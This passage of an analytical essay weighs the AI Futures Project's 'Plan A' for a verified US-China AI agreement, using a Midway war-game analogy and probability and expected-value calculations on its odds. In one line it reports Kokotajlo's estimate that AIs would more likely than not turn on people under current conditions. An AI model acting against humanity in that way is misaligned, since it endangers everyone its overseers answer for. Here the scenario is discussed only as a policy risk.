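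Kokotajlo gave Lawfare an example that helps explain the charge, although he offered it in support of scenario scrutiny. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their plan in war games. In one game, the player commanding the American fleet placed it to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans did not know about the attack. The Americans did know, and they won the battle much as the game had suggested. The Japanese had rehearsed their plan in detail without testing the assumption that mattered most, that the attack would be a surprise.

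The AI Futures Project defends Plan A as a recommendation, which can describe what a policy would achieve without predicting that anyone will adopt it. Kokotajlo says that a supplement on the plan's assumptions identifies its main recommendations, and that readers should take everything else as a prediction of what would follow. He regrets that the scenario did not make this division clearer. One unclear case is the income that the American government pays its citizens, and at a lower rate foreigners, once AI has taken most jobs. The team recommends some foreign aid of this kind but would prefer it to be larger, and eventually equal to what citizens receive. The smaller sum is its guess at what a real government would do.

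This defence works for the president's decision in 2029, because a scenario meant to advise a president may assume that the president takes the advice. But the scenario also requires the same country to keep making good decisions through the elections of 2032 and 2036, and advice to one president doesn't bind the next. China's consent and the cooperation of other countries are predictions, so they need evidence. Kokotajlo also says that the team chose only recommendations it could imagine politicians adopting, and the project calls the plan plausible enough to aim for. Those are claims about politics, and a critic is entitled to ask for the argument behind them.

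The AI Futures Project has tested the American decision by writing short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, in which the United States also negotiates with China. The talks fail every time because Washington won't let China verify American compliance. These scenarios show what happens if America chooses differently, and how much depends on that choice. But they don't show what would lead a president to choose Plan A. A harder test would be a scenario that starts with a president who is unsure about the danger, faces a hostile Senate and thinks America is winning, and then shows what could change that president's mind.

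Alexander gives another reason to write down an unlikely plan. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the future. He also presents Plan A as a minimum standard. When politicians propose to ban data centres or weaken safety rules, voters can ask them where their policy leads and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's. Plan A can serve both purposes even if it is unlikely. But governments must be able to carry out a crisis plan at short notice, so its value depends on whether someone has already built the monitoring equipment and trained the inspectors.

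Kokotajlo's own estimates show why a small chance can justify a lot of preparation. He puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A happens, and thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. Taking 50 percent as the figure without the plan, each extra percentage point of probability for Plan A would reduce the overall chance of catastrophe by

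0.01 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.0035

or about a third of a percentage point. Few other policies could claim as much, if his estimates are anywhere near right.

The calculation leaves out failed attempts. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* judges the plan by what would happen if people attempted it, which is a fairer standard for a recommendation. Suppose an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and success lowers the risk of catastrophe by 35 percentage points. The expected benefit is 7 points. Since the chance of failure is 80 percent, the attempt is worth making only if failure raises the risk by less than 8.75 points. If failure raises it by 10 points, for example, the expected harm is 8 points. Kokotajlo believes that a failed deal would be no worse than no deal, while Forethought's worry about stored-up compute implies that it could be considerably worse. Their disagreement matters more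 to the case for Plan A than whether its chance of success is 10 or 20 percent.

### What are the odds?

Suppose each of the four premises has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

or about one in four.

The condition "given that the ones before it hold" matters because the chance of all four premises holding depends on how they are related. If someone estimated each premise separately at 70 percent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent. The premises would probably hold or fail together. Two governments that trusted each other enough to admit inspectors would also find it easier to trade concessions, and good inspection would help the agreement last. Someone who multiplies the separate estimates as though the premises were unrelated will probably underestimate the branch's likelihood.

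The calculation also assumes that leaders want a deal. If the chance of that is 30 percent, the overall probability falls from 24 percent to about 7 percent.

Plan A's authors have given several estimates of how likely the plan is. Friedman reports a range of 3 to 15 percent. A summary published with the 80,000 Hours interview, which was recorded in late July, gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. The later range is higher at both ends, perhaps because it includes similar plans or because the Hugging Face break-in had happened by then. Kokotajlo's estimate of 15 percent, later 18, is near the top of each range. These figures are consistent with the project's description of the plan as a recommendation. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the authors said the plan "probably won't happen", because it depends on the American government deciding to change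 course.

These odds give a rough idea of how much political will the authors expect. Plan A needs every premise except stickiness. If each of those three premises has a 70 percent chance of holding, there is a 34 percent chance that all three hold. For Plan A to have a 5 percent chance overall, the chance that leaders want a deal would then have to be about 15 percent. For a 20 percent chance overall, it would have to be about 58 percent. If each premise has a 90 percent chance instead, the required chance that leaders want a deal falls to about 7 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second. The authors' odds therefore imply less political will when the case for verification and the other two premises is stronger.

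The estimates appear to cover only whether Plan A happens at all. If the agreement has a 5 to 20 percent chance of starting, the 48 percent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years leaves about a 3 to 10 percent chance that it starts and is still in good condition a decade later.

Plan A is one detailed version of an agreement among many, and another kind could be more likely. Kokotajlo thinks any major deal with China is unlikely, as is any rule that makes AI companies go much slower than they could. He thinks the complete publication of AI research is probably the least likely of Plan A's main elements, and some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would be enough. A deal without complete publication would require less of both governments and so might have a better chance, but inspectors and outside scientists would see much less of what the companies were doing.
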